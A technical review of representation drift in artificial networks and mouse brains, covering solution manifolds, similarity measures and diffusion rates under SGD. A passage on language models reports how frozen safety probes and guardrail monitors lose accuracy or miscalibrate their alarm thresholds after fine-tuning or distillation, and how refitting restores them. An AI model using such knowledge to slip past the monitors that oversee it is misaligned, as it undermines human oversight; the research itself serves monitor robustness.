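# Representation drift in artificial neural networks under continued training

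## What representation drift is and why a network allows it

Representation drift is a lasting, cumulative change in a neural network's internal activity while its task performance stays the same. Neuroscientists first described it in the brains of mice, calling it representational drift, and it also occurs in artificial networks that keep training after their performance has levelled off. It matters to anyone who studies a network's internal activity because further training can make a correct description of what a unit responds to out of date, even though the network's behaviour looks unchanged.

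An artificial neural network takes numbers that describe an input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes them through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after a simple nonlinear step. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are called hidden units. The representation of an input is the pattern of activity it produces in the hidden units, so in a layer of 1,000 units it is a list of 1,000 numbers. The readout is whatever turns the representation into an output. In an artificial network the readout is the later layers, in a brain it is a downstream area, and in an experiment it is often a decoder that researchers have fitted to recorded activity.

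Training sets the weights. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers it in many small steps. At each step the algorithm takes one example or a small batch, computes the direction in which each weight would have to move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a little that way. A batch is only a sample of the data, so its direction differs somewhat from the direction that the whole data set would give. This difference is sampling noise. It usually outlasts the learning: at the lowest point of the loss the pushes from different examples cancel on average, but they arrive one at a time, and each still moves the weights. (The exception is a network that fits every single example exactly and has nothing else in its loss. There the pushes shrink to zero.)

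Where continued training can move the weights depends on how many good settings there are. Modern networks are heavily overparameterised, with far more weights than the task requires, so a great many settings reach the same minimal loss. The connected set of such settings is the solution manifold. A degenerate direction is a direction in weight space along which the loss does not change. From any point on the solution manifold, the weights can move along it only in degenerate directions.

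### What counts as drift

*Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) connects the neuroscience of drift with research on networks that learn one task after another, and it offers a usable criterion for drift. Drift has occurred if the representation of a task has changed, performance on the task has not, and the change does not revert over time. A task here is a group of inputs about which a system has to make decisions, such as a collection of images to classify or a set of odours to tell apart.

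The condition on performance separates drift from learning and forgetting, in which the representation and the performance change together. For example, when an ordinary network trains on a new task with no precautions against forgetting, its responses to the old task's inputs usually change a great deal and its performance on the old task collapses. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and van der Veldt and colleagues do not count it as drift, however large the internal change.

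The condition on reversion distinguishes drift from fluctuation. A neuron may respond more strongly on a day when the animal is alert and more weakly the next day, and the weights of an artificial network jitter from batch to batch. If something reverses these changes, they do not add up, and two recordings a month apart will differ no more than two recordings a day apart. With drift, the difference grows with the interval. A single before-and-after comparison therefore cannot distinguish drift from fluctuation, and van der Veldt and colleagues recommend measuring as often as possible over long periods. They also repeat a warning from earlier work in neuroscience that the definition assumes identical inputs and behaviour at the two times, which hardly ever occur in a living animal. A mouse may run a little faster or sniff a little differently, and some of the change in its neurons may reflect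 that.

Drift is easier to measure in artificial networks, because a researcher can save copies of the weights (checkpoints) at several moments in training, feed them all the same inputs and compare their hidden layers number by number. Two checkpoints can perform equally well and still give different outputs, because performance is usually an average such as accuracy. They can both score 90 percent but err on different examples. The mathematics that follows concerns a stricter condition than equal performance, under which the hidden layer can change while the output for every input stays the same.

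### The same output from a different hidden layer

The simplest network with this freedom has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. A weight matrix U maps an input x to the hidden vector h = Ux, and a second matrix W maps h to the output WUx. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W with WQ and U with Q⁻¹U changes the hidden vector to Q⁻¹h but leaves the output the same, because WQQ⁻¹Ux = WUx.

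A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Suppose its task is to copy two numbers from input to output, and at first each hidden unit carries one of them. Let Q be a 90-degree rotation, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). For the input (2, 1), the calculation is as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights U, one row per hidden unit | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, 1) and (−1, 0) |
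| Hidden vector | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |
| Readout weights W, one row per output | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0, −1) and (1, 0) |
| Output | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Output if the old readout stays in place | (2, 1) | (1, −2) |

Before the rotation, hidden unit 1 carried the first number. Afterwards it carries the second, and unit 2 carries the first with its sign reversed. If unit 1 had been labelled "the first number", that label would now be wrong, although the network still copies its input exactly. The output is unchanged only because the readout changed along with the hidden units. With the old readout, the network would return (1, −2), as the last row of the table shows.

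The network can also move gradually from one arrangement to the other. A rotation by 45 degrees gives a hidden vector of about (2.12, −0.71), and the matching readout still produces the output (2, 1). The same holds for every angle in between, so the weights can travel the whole way in arbitrarily small steps without raising the loss. This path is part of a solution manifold, and the direction of travel along it is a degenerate direction.

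Q need not be a rotation for the cancellation to work. It might double the readout weights and halve the input weights, for example, which shrinks the hidden vector to (1, 0.5) and leaves the output at (2, 1). What restricts this freedom in practice is weight decay, also known as L2 regularisation, a common addition to the loss that penalises the sum of the squared weights. In the two-unit network that sum is 4 both before and after the rotation. After the doubling and halving it is 8.5. With weight decay in the loss, the stretched network is therefore no longer as good as the original, whereas the rotated one still is. (Weight decay would also pull all these weights slightly towards zero, which does not affect the comparison.)

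Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, worked out the general case for this copying task, with SGD that takes one example at a time. Under weight decay, Q must be orthogonal (a rotation or a reflection). For n inputs and p hidden units, with p at least as large as n, the solution manifold has np − n(n+1)/2 dimensions. With two inputs and two hidden units, there is one dimension, the angle of the rotation. With ten inputs and 100 hidden units, there are 945 dimensions in a network of 2,000 weights. Without weight decay there would be 1,900, since a perfect copy imposes only 100 equations on the weights, so weight decay removes about half of the freedom.

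The same setting shows how fluctuation differs from drift in an artificial network. Sampling noise pushes the weights in many directions. If a push takes them off the solution manifold, the loss rises and later steps bring them back, which is fluctuation. Along the manifold the loss is level, so no force restores the weights and displacements can accumulate as drift, which Pashakhanloo and Koulakov treat as diffusion. In these degenerate directions, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has an eigenvalue of zero.

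In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) proved that if nothing penalises large weights, the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network can change almost without limit while its weights stay optimal. They derived equations for the complete set of optimal weights for any training data, then identified regions within it. In the least restricted region, the hidden layer must keep the information the task requires but can otherwise take nearly any shape. As a demonstration, they chose optimal weights for a task about items in a hierarchy so that the items' hidden representations, plotted together, form the outline of an elephant. In the region with the smallest total squared weight, the representations are unique up to a rotation or reflection. Individual units can still change completely there, but the similarity between the representations of any two inputs cannot,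 which matters when measuring drift.

Braun and colleagues also simulated a random walk along the solution manifold. The network's output stayed constant, but a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start quickly became inaccurate. The last row of the table shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A failing decoder is therefore poor evidence that a network has lost information or changed what it computes, because the representation may only have drifted since the decoder was fitted.

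### What survives in nonlinear networks

Real networks have nonlinear steps, so most of the rotations would change their output. A common nonlinear step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLUs in the rotated two-unit network, the hidden vector (1, −2) becomes (1, 0). The information about the first input number is lost, and the output is (0, 1). A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so replacing the units with arbitrary mixtures of them can change the output.

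Braun and colleagues list changes that still leave a network's output exactly the same. One can permute the units of a layer, as long as each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. One can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number α and its outgoing weights by 1/α, because a ReLU's output scales in proportion to its input. One can also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a "nuisance" unit whose outgoing weights are zero, which can respond to anything without affecting the output.

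These symmetries give the network less freedom than rotations do. A permutation is a jump from one arrangement to another, and the symmetry does not by itself provide a path of constant loss between them. Rescaling is continuous, but weight decay again removes this freedom, because only one value of α minimizes the sum of squares for each unit. If a ReLU network had only these symmetries, one might expect fairly little gradual drift once weight decay had fixed the scale of each unit.

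Other flat directions depend on the data. A finite training set often leaves some combinations of inputs unused. For example, if a pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it can take any value without affecting the training loss. These weights don't alter the representations of the training images, only those of new images in which the pixel lights up. Other data-dependent flat directions do change the representations of training images. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They then used a purpose-built optimisation to make its hidden activity on 1,024 of the training images resemble a picture of two elephants, while the predicted label of every training image stayed the same. In this experiment they preserved only the labels and let the exact outputs vary, which is the looser standard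 of "performance" that most studies of drift apply.

Nobody has a full description of the solution manifold of a general nonlinear network, even one with two layers. The results so far also show what is possible rather than what training does. Finding the elephant took a deliberate search, and Braun and colleagues say they set aside the question of how a learning algorithm would arrive at any particular solution. Only observation can show whether a working network moves among these solutions, and the first observations came from animals.

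### Where the term comes from

Drift became visible once neuroscientists could follow the same neurons for weeks. Ziv et al. (2013) recorded from the hippocampus of mice, a region that contains place cells, which are neurons that are active when the animal is in a particular spot. Using a miniature microscope mounted on the head, they tracked 515 to 1,040 cells per mouse in ten sessions over 45 days, as the animals ran back and forth on a familiar track. The set of cells that coded for place kept changing. Two sessions five days apart had about 25 percent of these cells in common, and two sessions 30 days apart about 15 percent. Cells that did return almost always had the same preferred spot, and a decoder from 30 days earlier could still locate the mouse, with a median error of at most about 13 centimetres on an 84-centimetre track. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization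 of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, used a task that tests performance better than running along a track does. For about a month they followed neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that links what an animal senses to what it does, while five expert mice ran through a virtual maze and turned left or right according to the colour of its walls. On any one day about 29 percent of the active neurons carried information about which kind of trial it was, but only about 2 percent of these informative cells did so on every day on which the team could identify them. The animals' performance stayed mostly stable. In other mice, silencing the area cut correct choices from about 85 percent to little better than chance, so the task needed the area where the activity was changing, though the silencing may have spread somewhat beyond it.

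The most thorough change was found in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (a 2020 preprint, published in *Nature* in 2021), Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues recorded the same 379 neurons in six mice for 32 days, using electrodes cemented in place. A classifier that could identify odours from the neurons' activity on the first day performed close to chance by the last. The activity pattern for a given odour rotated by roughly one degree a day, where 90 degrees means no resemblance. These changes accumulated, which suggests they were not just fluctuations around a fixed average. The mice in these recordings were only exposed to odours and had no task. In a separate experiment, five mice learned to associate one odour with a foot shock. They kept trying to escape from only that odour, even though its representation drifted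 about as fast as the others. Representations of odours that the mice smelled every day drifted more slowly. Biological drift therefore varies in degree, since an old decoder still worked passably after a month in the hippocampus but not in the olfactory cortex.

A solution manifold explains how such change can be harmless, but not what moves a network along it or whether anything important has changed. There are several competing explanations, some of which are compatible. The units may change while the code stays the same, because the network has only rotated or relabelled its representations and the relations among inputs are intact. Drift may instead be an undirected random walk among equally good solutions, sustained by noise in learning. That noise could also be biased towards some of these solutions, moving the network towards flatter and sparser ones. Finally, drift may be a by-product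 of learning other things, as updates for new tasks disturb the old representations and the network adjusts to keep its old abilities.

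## The view that the units change but the code does not

The simplest of these explanations is that drift changes little more than the coordinates of a representation. The hidden vector of an input is a point in a space with one axis per unit. If all the points rotate together, the activity of every unit changes, but the distances between the points and the information a decoder could extract from them stay the same.

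There is a good case for this view. In several mathematical theories of learning, a network's performance depends on its hidden layers only through the similarities between the representations of different inputs. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) points out that rotating a layer's activity preserves these similarities, so every neuron could change its responses while behaviour stays the same. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) found that artificial networks that learned a series of tasks kept the coarse organisation of classes while their representations drifted.

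Some animal recordings also fit this view. According to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, earlier studies found that drift within single cortical regions was consistent with rotations and reflections. In the recordings that *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) analyses, the similarities between stimuli changed from session to session, but by nearly the same amount whether the sessions were close together or far apart. If that is right, the geometry only fluctuates while the neurons drift. Shifting all the points together would also preserve the distances between them, and *The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* describes something close to this. Over 32 days, the changes over time were at right angles to the differences between contexts, so a decoder tuned to one period could still identify the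 context weeks later.

### Four measures and a worked example

How much a representation seems to have changed depends heavily on the measure. Researchers commonly use four, and each ignores something.

The most direct measure compares units one at a time. It correlates each unit's activity across a test set at the first checkpoint with its activity on the same inputs at the second, then averages the correlations over all units. Changes in a unit's average activity or in the overall strength of its responses do not affect this average, but a harmless exchange of roles between two units lowers it.

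The overlap between the most active units at two checkpoints is a coarser measure. The units that respond most strongly to a concept at a given checkpoint form its carrier set, and turnover is the share of the first carrier set that is missing from the second. This measure ignores units outside the sets and changes in strength within them, and it counts a unit that drops just below the cut-off the same as one that stops responding.

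Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, starts from pairs of inputs instead of units. Let X hold the activity at the first checkpoint, with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract each column's mean. Let Y be the same for the second checkpoint. The matrix XXᵀ then contains the inner product of every pair of hidden vectors, which is a record of how alike the layer makes any two inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers, and it works out as

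CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If Y is a rotated copy of X, so that Y = XQ, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ and CKA is exactly 1. CKA also ignores reflections, permutations of the units, a common shift of all the points and uniform scaling. It does not ignore unequal stretching. Kornblith and colleagues stopped there on purpose. They proved that a measure which ignores every invertible linear change cannot tell representations apart once a layer has at least as many units as there are test inputs (provided that the inputs' vectors are linearly independent).

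Finally, decoders measure what can be read from a layer. Researchers fit a decoder at the first checkpoint, apply it unchanged at the second, and then fit a new one there for comparison. A linear decoder reads a single direction, so movement at right angles to that direction does not affect the old decoder's output. The refitted decoder performs equally well after any invertible linear change. If the old decoder fails and the refitted one works, the layer still contains the information but encodes it differently. Both results apply only to the property that the decoder reads.

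A layer with two units and four inputs is enough to compare the measures. Suppose the hidden vectors are A = (3, 1), B = (3, −1), C = (−3, 1) and D = (−3, −1), and only A and B belong to a category. Unit 1 carries the category, and a decoder that classifies an input as a member whenever unit 1 is positive makes no mistakes. The carrier set is the one unit whose mean response to members most exceeds its mean response to non-members. Rotating all four vectors by 90 degrees gives A = (−1, 3), B = (1, 3), C = (−1, −3) and D = (1, −3). The table also includes a smaller rotation and a change that halves unit 1's activity and doubles unit 2's.

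| Measure | Rotation by 30° | Rotation by 90° | Unit 1 halved, unit 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation unit by unit | 0.74 | 0 | 1 |
| Overlap of carrier sets | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy of the old decoder | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy of a refitted decoder | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the 90-degree rotation, XᵀX has 36 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 4 and 36, and YᵀX has −4 and 36 off the diagonal. The numerator of CKA is therefore 36² + 4² = 1,312, the denominator is √1,312 × √1,312, and the score is 1. This rotation is a total change by the first two measures but no change by CKA, while the old decoder's accuracy has fallen to chance. Only CKA detects the stretching. After the 30-degree rotation, the old decoder still classifies everything correctly, and it would do so up to about 72 degrees, so an old decoder that still works is weak evidence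 that a representation has not changed.

CKA can also stay high when information is lost. If unit 2 in the example fell silent, A and B would have identical hidden vectors and no decoder could tell them apart. CKA would still be 0.99, because unit 2 contributes so little of the total variation. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) makes the general point that the directions with the largest variation dominate the score. Drift may disturb this kind of fine detail in particular. In *Representational drift changes the encoding of fast and slow-varying natural scene features* (2023), drift scrambled which frames of a scene were nearest neighbours, but there was no significant difference for neighbourhoods of more than four frames. A decoder fixed on the first session got worse for every feature of the scene. The change in nearest neighbours is hard to reconcile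 with a pure rotation, which would preserve them.

A low CKA is also hard to interpret. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case where moving a single input in one of two identical representations lowers the score almost to zero, even though the classes remain just as separable. Duplicating features can have the same effect, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

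### When a shared function means a shared geometry

The question of whether drift can change more than coordinates has an exact answer for two-layer linear networks. The regions that Braun and colleagues identified fall into four classes, which differ in which quantity, if any, is minimized. U and W are again the input and readout weights, and UX is the hidden activity on the training inputs.

| Class of solution | Sum of squares that is minimal | Similarities between hidden representations |
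|---|---|---|
| General | None | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The whole input-output map, WU | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activity UX and readout weights W together | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | All weights, U and W together | Fixed by the training data |

Within either minimum-norm class, only rotations and reflections of the hidden layer remain possible, so the view that drift is a change of coordinates is simply correct there. (The two minimum-norm classes generally have different geometries from each other, so even here a comparison across classes gives imperfect similarity for the same function.)

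Braun and colleagues ran their random walks for 100 steps in small networks with six inputs, 16 hidden units, two outputs and four training examples. For the least restricted class, each step added noise to the weights and then used gradient descent to return them to the solution manifold. The representational similarities between inputs changed unpredictably during walks among least-squares solutions but stayed constant among minimum-norm solutions. A decoder fitted at the start fails in both cases, but the conclusion that only the coordinates have changed is justified only for the minimum-norm classes.

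They also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. Prediction quality depended more on the class of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. The similarity of two networks' hidden activity, whether high or low, therefore does not prove whether they compute the same function.

The view holds only if something pushes a network into the minimum-norm classes, and better generalisation does not. Braun and colleagues showed that a network can have the lowest possible error on a second, unseen data set and still have an almost arbitrary hidden layer. Robustness to noisy inputs does not push the network there either. Input noise of variance σ² adds (σ²/2)‖WU‖² to the expected loss, which depends only on the product WU, so any two hidden layers that yield the same product are equally robust.

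Noise in the readout weights reaches the output multiplied by the hidden activity, and noise in the input weights reaches it multiplied by the readout weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss is (‖UX‖² + ‖W‖² + c)/2P, where P is the number of training examples and c is a constant. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimize this loss, so the task determines the geometry of any network that must withstand noise in its weights.

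The same trade-off appeared in ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits. Versions with rescaled, duplicated or nuisance units computed the same function, but their errors rose faster when noise was added to the weights. Duplication did less harm because the copies average out some of the noise. Braun and colleagues suggest that regularisation which favours small weights could supply the necessary pressure in practice. They call this an inductive bias and not a general principle, which seems right because whether two checkpoints share a geometry depends on how the network was trained and has to be checked.

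### Old and refitted decoders in trained models

The obvious practical objection to this view is that anything reading particular units or fixed directions fails after a large enough rotation, however well the geometry has survived, as the old readout did in the copying example. This is a problem for probes, the decoders that researchers attach to a model's hidden activity, because they can't adapt as training continues the way later layers can.

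Most tests of old probes compare a model before and after further training that was meant to change its behaviour, so they do not isolate drift in the strict sense. They do measure how much of a change is a change of coordinates. The neatest design is in *Diagnosing Catastrophe* (2023), in which Anthes, Thorat and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten tasks in succession. The original readouts soon failed on old tasks, while refitted ones lost much less accuracy. The researchers then rotated, shifted and uniformly scaled the new representations to fit the old ones as closely as possible, and tried the original readouts again. This closed about half of the gap between the original and refitted readouts. The other half came from changes that deformed the geometry of the representations without removing the information.

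The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise unsafe requests in four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees between a base model and its successors. Probe performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random unsafe request above a random safe one, with 0.5 for guessing. On the test set that supplied the training prompts, with each type of prompt held out in turn, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. The two-unit example shows why such a large rotation can do so little harm. After a rotation by an angle θ, a decoder that reads the old direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the distance between the groups, which is 0.87 for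 30 degrees. For the successors made by distillation, which here means training on a stronger model's written reasoning, Tsatsos calculated that rotation alone would leave 82 to 86 percent of the separation, while the probes actually kept 88 to 98 percent.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many more failures than Tsatsos did. Duan tested probes for four properties on two chat models. After fine-tuning with small sets of added weights, between 43 and 54 percent of the old probes lost at least 0.05 in AUC. After quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, about 2 percent did. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the probes that Duan trained on the same collection of prompts as Tsatsos were the most stable of the four kinds. They had losses of that size in 8 percent of cases, compared with 57 percent for probes that detect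 personal information. How well an old probe holds up seems to depend a good deal on what it detects.

The repairs in Duan are among the best evidence for the coordinate view in language models, because they show that the information had moved but was still there. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. In a smaller set of tests, realigning the new activity with the old, without any labels, fixed all 111 cases that needed repair. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found a similar pattern during pretraining. The carrier sets for pieces of Python grammar kept changing, but a linear probe could identify those pieces with a median accuracy of at least 0.998 at each of three checkpoints.

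Refitting a probe does not always fully restore its accuracy. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, using a probe that identified which item in the prompt belonged to which name. The old probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and a probe refitted at each checkpoint still fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss, but they warn against attributing that half to rotation and the rest to lost information, because a refitted linear probe can also fail when the information has taken a form that no linear probe can read.

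A stable AUC also does not guarantee that a probe still works as an alarm, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks inputs and does not change when all the scores shift by the same amount. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports old probes whose AUC moved by less than 0.01 in all nine tests, although their false-alarm rate ended up far from its target in most of them. Resetting the threshold brought the rate back to within a factor of two of the target every time.

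### How freely a nonlinear network can rotate

The hidden layers of a linear network can be rotated without changing its output if the later weights compensate, but this does not hold for networks with ReLUs. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested how much this matters in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They trained a small image classifier to 92 percent accuracy, applied a random rotation to one layer just before its nonlinear step, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones. The retrained layers could not undo the rotation, and accuracy fell considerably, with larger drops when the rotated layer was deeper. When they rotated and froze the layers one after another, accuracy was about as low as if those layers had kept random, untrained weights.

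The nonlinear step acts on each unit separately, which makes the units' own axes special. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) confirmed this by building activation functions with different preferred axes. After training, the activity clustered around the new axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that networks trained from different random starting points also match each other better along their own units than along rotated axes. The match is far from complete, and Brown and colleagues found that even very wide networks do not converge on one set of axes. Many arrangements work equally well, though arbitrarily rotating a good one usually makes it work less well.

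A random rotation is also much harsher than anything training does in a few steps, so the experiment does not exclude small or partial rotations. Nearly all modern language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. This stream may be freer to rotate than the rest of the model. Brown and colleagues note that no step acts on it unit by unit in any obvious way, and they cite work in which transformers learned representations there that do not depend on the axes. Duan and Tsatsos both read their probes from the residual stream. The carrier sets that Wilam followed consist of units inside the layers, where a nonlinear step does act on each unit. The coordinate view is therefore more plausible for the probe results than for the turnover of those units, which free rotation probably cannot explain.

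### Noise floors and fixed intervals

None of these measures is zero when nothing has changed. A carrier set depends on the sample of prompts, so a different sample would give a somewhat different set for the same weights. Wilam measured this effect by generating the whole set of prompts twice from one design. At a single checkpoint, the two carrier sets for a piece of grammar overlapped by 0.84, so the noise floor is a turnover of 0.16. Only turnover above that counts as change. Turnover also has a ceiling, because different pieces of grammar share some carriers. Even complete replacement would raise it only 0.73 to 0.80 above the floor.

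Recordings from animals need the same correction. *Representational Drift and Learning-Induced Stabilization in the Olfactory Cortex* (2024) splits each day's trials into odd- and even-numbered sets and measures the angle between their average responses to the same odour. Since both sets come from the same day, this angle reflects ordinary variability, and the paper corrects its estimate of drift accordingly.

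CKA can be high even when two representations have nothing in common. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it approaches 1 even for random matrices when units far outnumber inputs. For independent random activity in p units and n inputs, the expected score is roughly p/(n + p). With 1,000 units and 100 inputs, that is 0.91, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a stable code. Using a debiased version of CKA or a larger set of test inputs removes most of this bias.

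The interval between checkpoints matters as much as the floor. In a free random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so checkpoints 40,000 steps apart will differ about twice as much as checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, even at the same rate of drift. Researchers often save checkpoints less frequently as training goes on. In the later part of the record that Wilam used, the gap between neighbouring checkpoints grew from 5,000 to 91,000 steps, so comparing neighbours would have mixed the rate of drift with the length of the gap. He therefore compared pairs whose gaps fell within a fixed range, such as 20,000 to 30,000 steps, at different points in training.

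With both precautions, the coordinate view can be tested. If it is correct, the change in single units should rise further above its noise floor as the interval grows, while the change in the distances between inputs should stay constant.

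## The view that drift is a random walk among equally good solutions

On the random-walk view, the sampling noise that remains after learning is enough to make a hidden layer drift if it is free to rotate, and this drift has no preferred direction. The squared distance from the start should therefore grow in proportion to the number of steps, as in any free random walk, and no property of the solution, such as flatness or sparseness, should steadily rise or fall.

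Drift is best understood in the copying network, for which Pashakhanloo and Koulakov calculated its rate. Their derivation also shows that the noise causes drift only indirectly.

### How sampling noise turns into rotation

With U and W again the input and readout weights, the network's loss on one example x is

½‖x − WUx‖² + (γ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖U‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries and γ is the strength of weight decay. For n independent Gaussian inputs with a variance of 1, the average loss is lowest when U is the transpose of W and WU equals 1 − γ times the identity matrix. Weight decay therefore makes the trained network undershoot a little: with γ = 0.04 it returns 96 percent of each input. The undershoot is also what keeps the noise alive. An unusually large input pushes the weights to grow, an unusually small one lets weight decay shrink them, and the two effects cancel only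 on average.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov split the weights into the nearest point on the solution manifold and a deviation at right angles to it, in the normal directions. The loss curves upwards there, and the deviation follows an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of something that random kicks push away from a point and a spring-like force pulls back. For a single normal direction it reads

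dρ = −λρ dt + √η c dB.

Here ρ is the deviation, λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction (an eigenvalue of the Hessian), η is the learning rate, c is the typical size of the sampling noise and dB is a random increment. One unit of the time t corresponds to 1/η training steps. Because the first term opposes the deviation and grows with it, the fluctuation in ρ settles at a variance of ηc²/(2λ). With η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04, the hidden vector of a stimulus of length 1 has a length of about 0.98, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. A deviation shrinks to about a third of its size in roughly 100 steps.

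When the weights are on the manifold, no single example pushes them along it, so drift is not simply the sum of such pushes. Moving along the manifold changes neither the output for any example nor the sum of the squared weights. The loss is therefore constant along it for every example, not just on average, and a gradient has no component in a direction in which its function is constant.

When the weights are slightly off the manifold, the cancellation is incomplete. The push is still at right angles to the directions that would rotate the hidden layer from the current weights, but these directions are slightly tilted relative to the manifold at its nearest point. The push therefore has a small component along the manifold, proportional to the deviation. After one example pushes the weights off the manifold, another shifts them slightly along it before they return, and nothing reverses this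 shift.

This two-stage mechanism explains why drift depends so strongly on the learning rate η. The squared length of a step is proportional to η², and the component along the manifold also depends on the variance of the deviation, which is proportional to η. The rate of drift therefore grows with η³.

The resulting movement is a rigid rotation of all the representations together, although the fluctuations briefly alter lengths and angles. The random-walk view, which describes the cause of the change, and the coordinate view, which describes its geometry, are therefore both correct for this network. The rotation stays within the n-dimensional space that the representations already occupy, so in the earlier example with ten inputs and 100 hidden units, sampling noise moves the network in only 45 of the manifold's 945 dimensions.

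### How fast the copying network drifts

For the Gaussian inputs, the result is

D = (1/16) · η³γ⁴(n + 2)/(1 − γ).

D is the diffusion rate for the representations of two stimuli at right angles to each other. It equals half the mean squared angle, in radians, by which one representation rotates towards the other in a single training step, so the mean squared angle after t steps is 2Dt. As before, η is the learning rate, γ the strength of weight decay and n the number of inputs. The formula for D does not include the number of hidden units.

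With n = 10, η = 0.005 and γ = 0.04, η³ is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, γ⁴ is 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and n + 2 is 12, which gives D = 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ per step. For a typical rotation of one radian (57 degrees), 2Dt must reach 1, which takes about 2 × 10¹² steps. A representation can rotate towards nine others at once, so its total rate is nine times higher, but a rotation of this size still takes over 200 billion steps. Doubling the learning rate makes drift eight times faster and reduces the time for a pair to 250 billion steps. Doubling the weight decay makes drift nearly 17 times faster.

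At these settings, drift occurs too slowly to notice in an ordinary training run. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov measured it in simulation by starting more than 10,000 copies of a network from the same point, training each on different random samples and averaging the squared angles. The results matched the theory closely. The rate depends strongly on the settings. With three inputs and both η and γ at 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 140,000 times faster, which would produce a one-radian rotation within 15 million steps.

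The rate of drift also depends on how often a stimulus appears. In a second set of calculations, one stimulus appeared with probability α and all other inputs came from the Gaussian distribution. When the frequent stimulus makes up half of all inputs, it drifts at 46 percent of the rate for the others, according to the formulas for large n. The main reason is that training corrects errors on a frequent stimulus more often. Its representation then fluctuates less, with a tenth of the variance in length of a rare stimulus, which leaves less deviation to turn into drift. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also suggest that the axis of rotation lies closer, on average, to the frequent stimulus, and points near an axis move less.

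The representation of the frequent stimulus drifts more slowly only relative to those of the other stimuli. By the same formulas, it drifts almost four times as fast as in a network trained only on Gaussian inputs, and the others drift eight times as fast, because making one stimulus common makes all the others rare. The prediction fits the slower drift of familiar odours in mice, and it can be tested in language models, which are trained on some words far more often than others.

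### Inputs that the task ignores

Weight decay supplies all the noise in the copying network, so the drift could be specific to that penalty. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, identified a more general source of drift, the inputs that the network has learned to ignore.

The simplest example is a one-layer network with n inputs and fewer outputs, m, that learns by Oja's rule. This Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, with a correction that keeps the weights from growing without limit. The output is y = Wx, and each input changes the weights by ΔW = ηy(x − Wᵀy)ᵀ. After training, the outputs represent the m directions in which the inputs vary most and filter out the other n − m. Any rotation of the outputs is an equally good solution.

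At a solution, the update reduces to η(Wx∥)x⊥ᵀ, where x∥ is the part of the input that the network represents and x⊥ is the part it ignores. An input that has only one of these parts changes nothing. If both are present, their product pushes the weights off the solution manifold, and the same two-stage mechanism turns these deviations into rotation. The rate at which the representations of two input directions r and s rotate into each other is

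D = (η³/16) Σₖ vₖ² [vᵣ/(1 − vₖ/vᵣ) + vₛ/(1 − vₖ/vₛ)].

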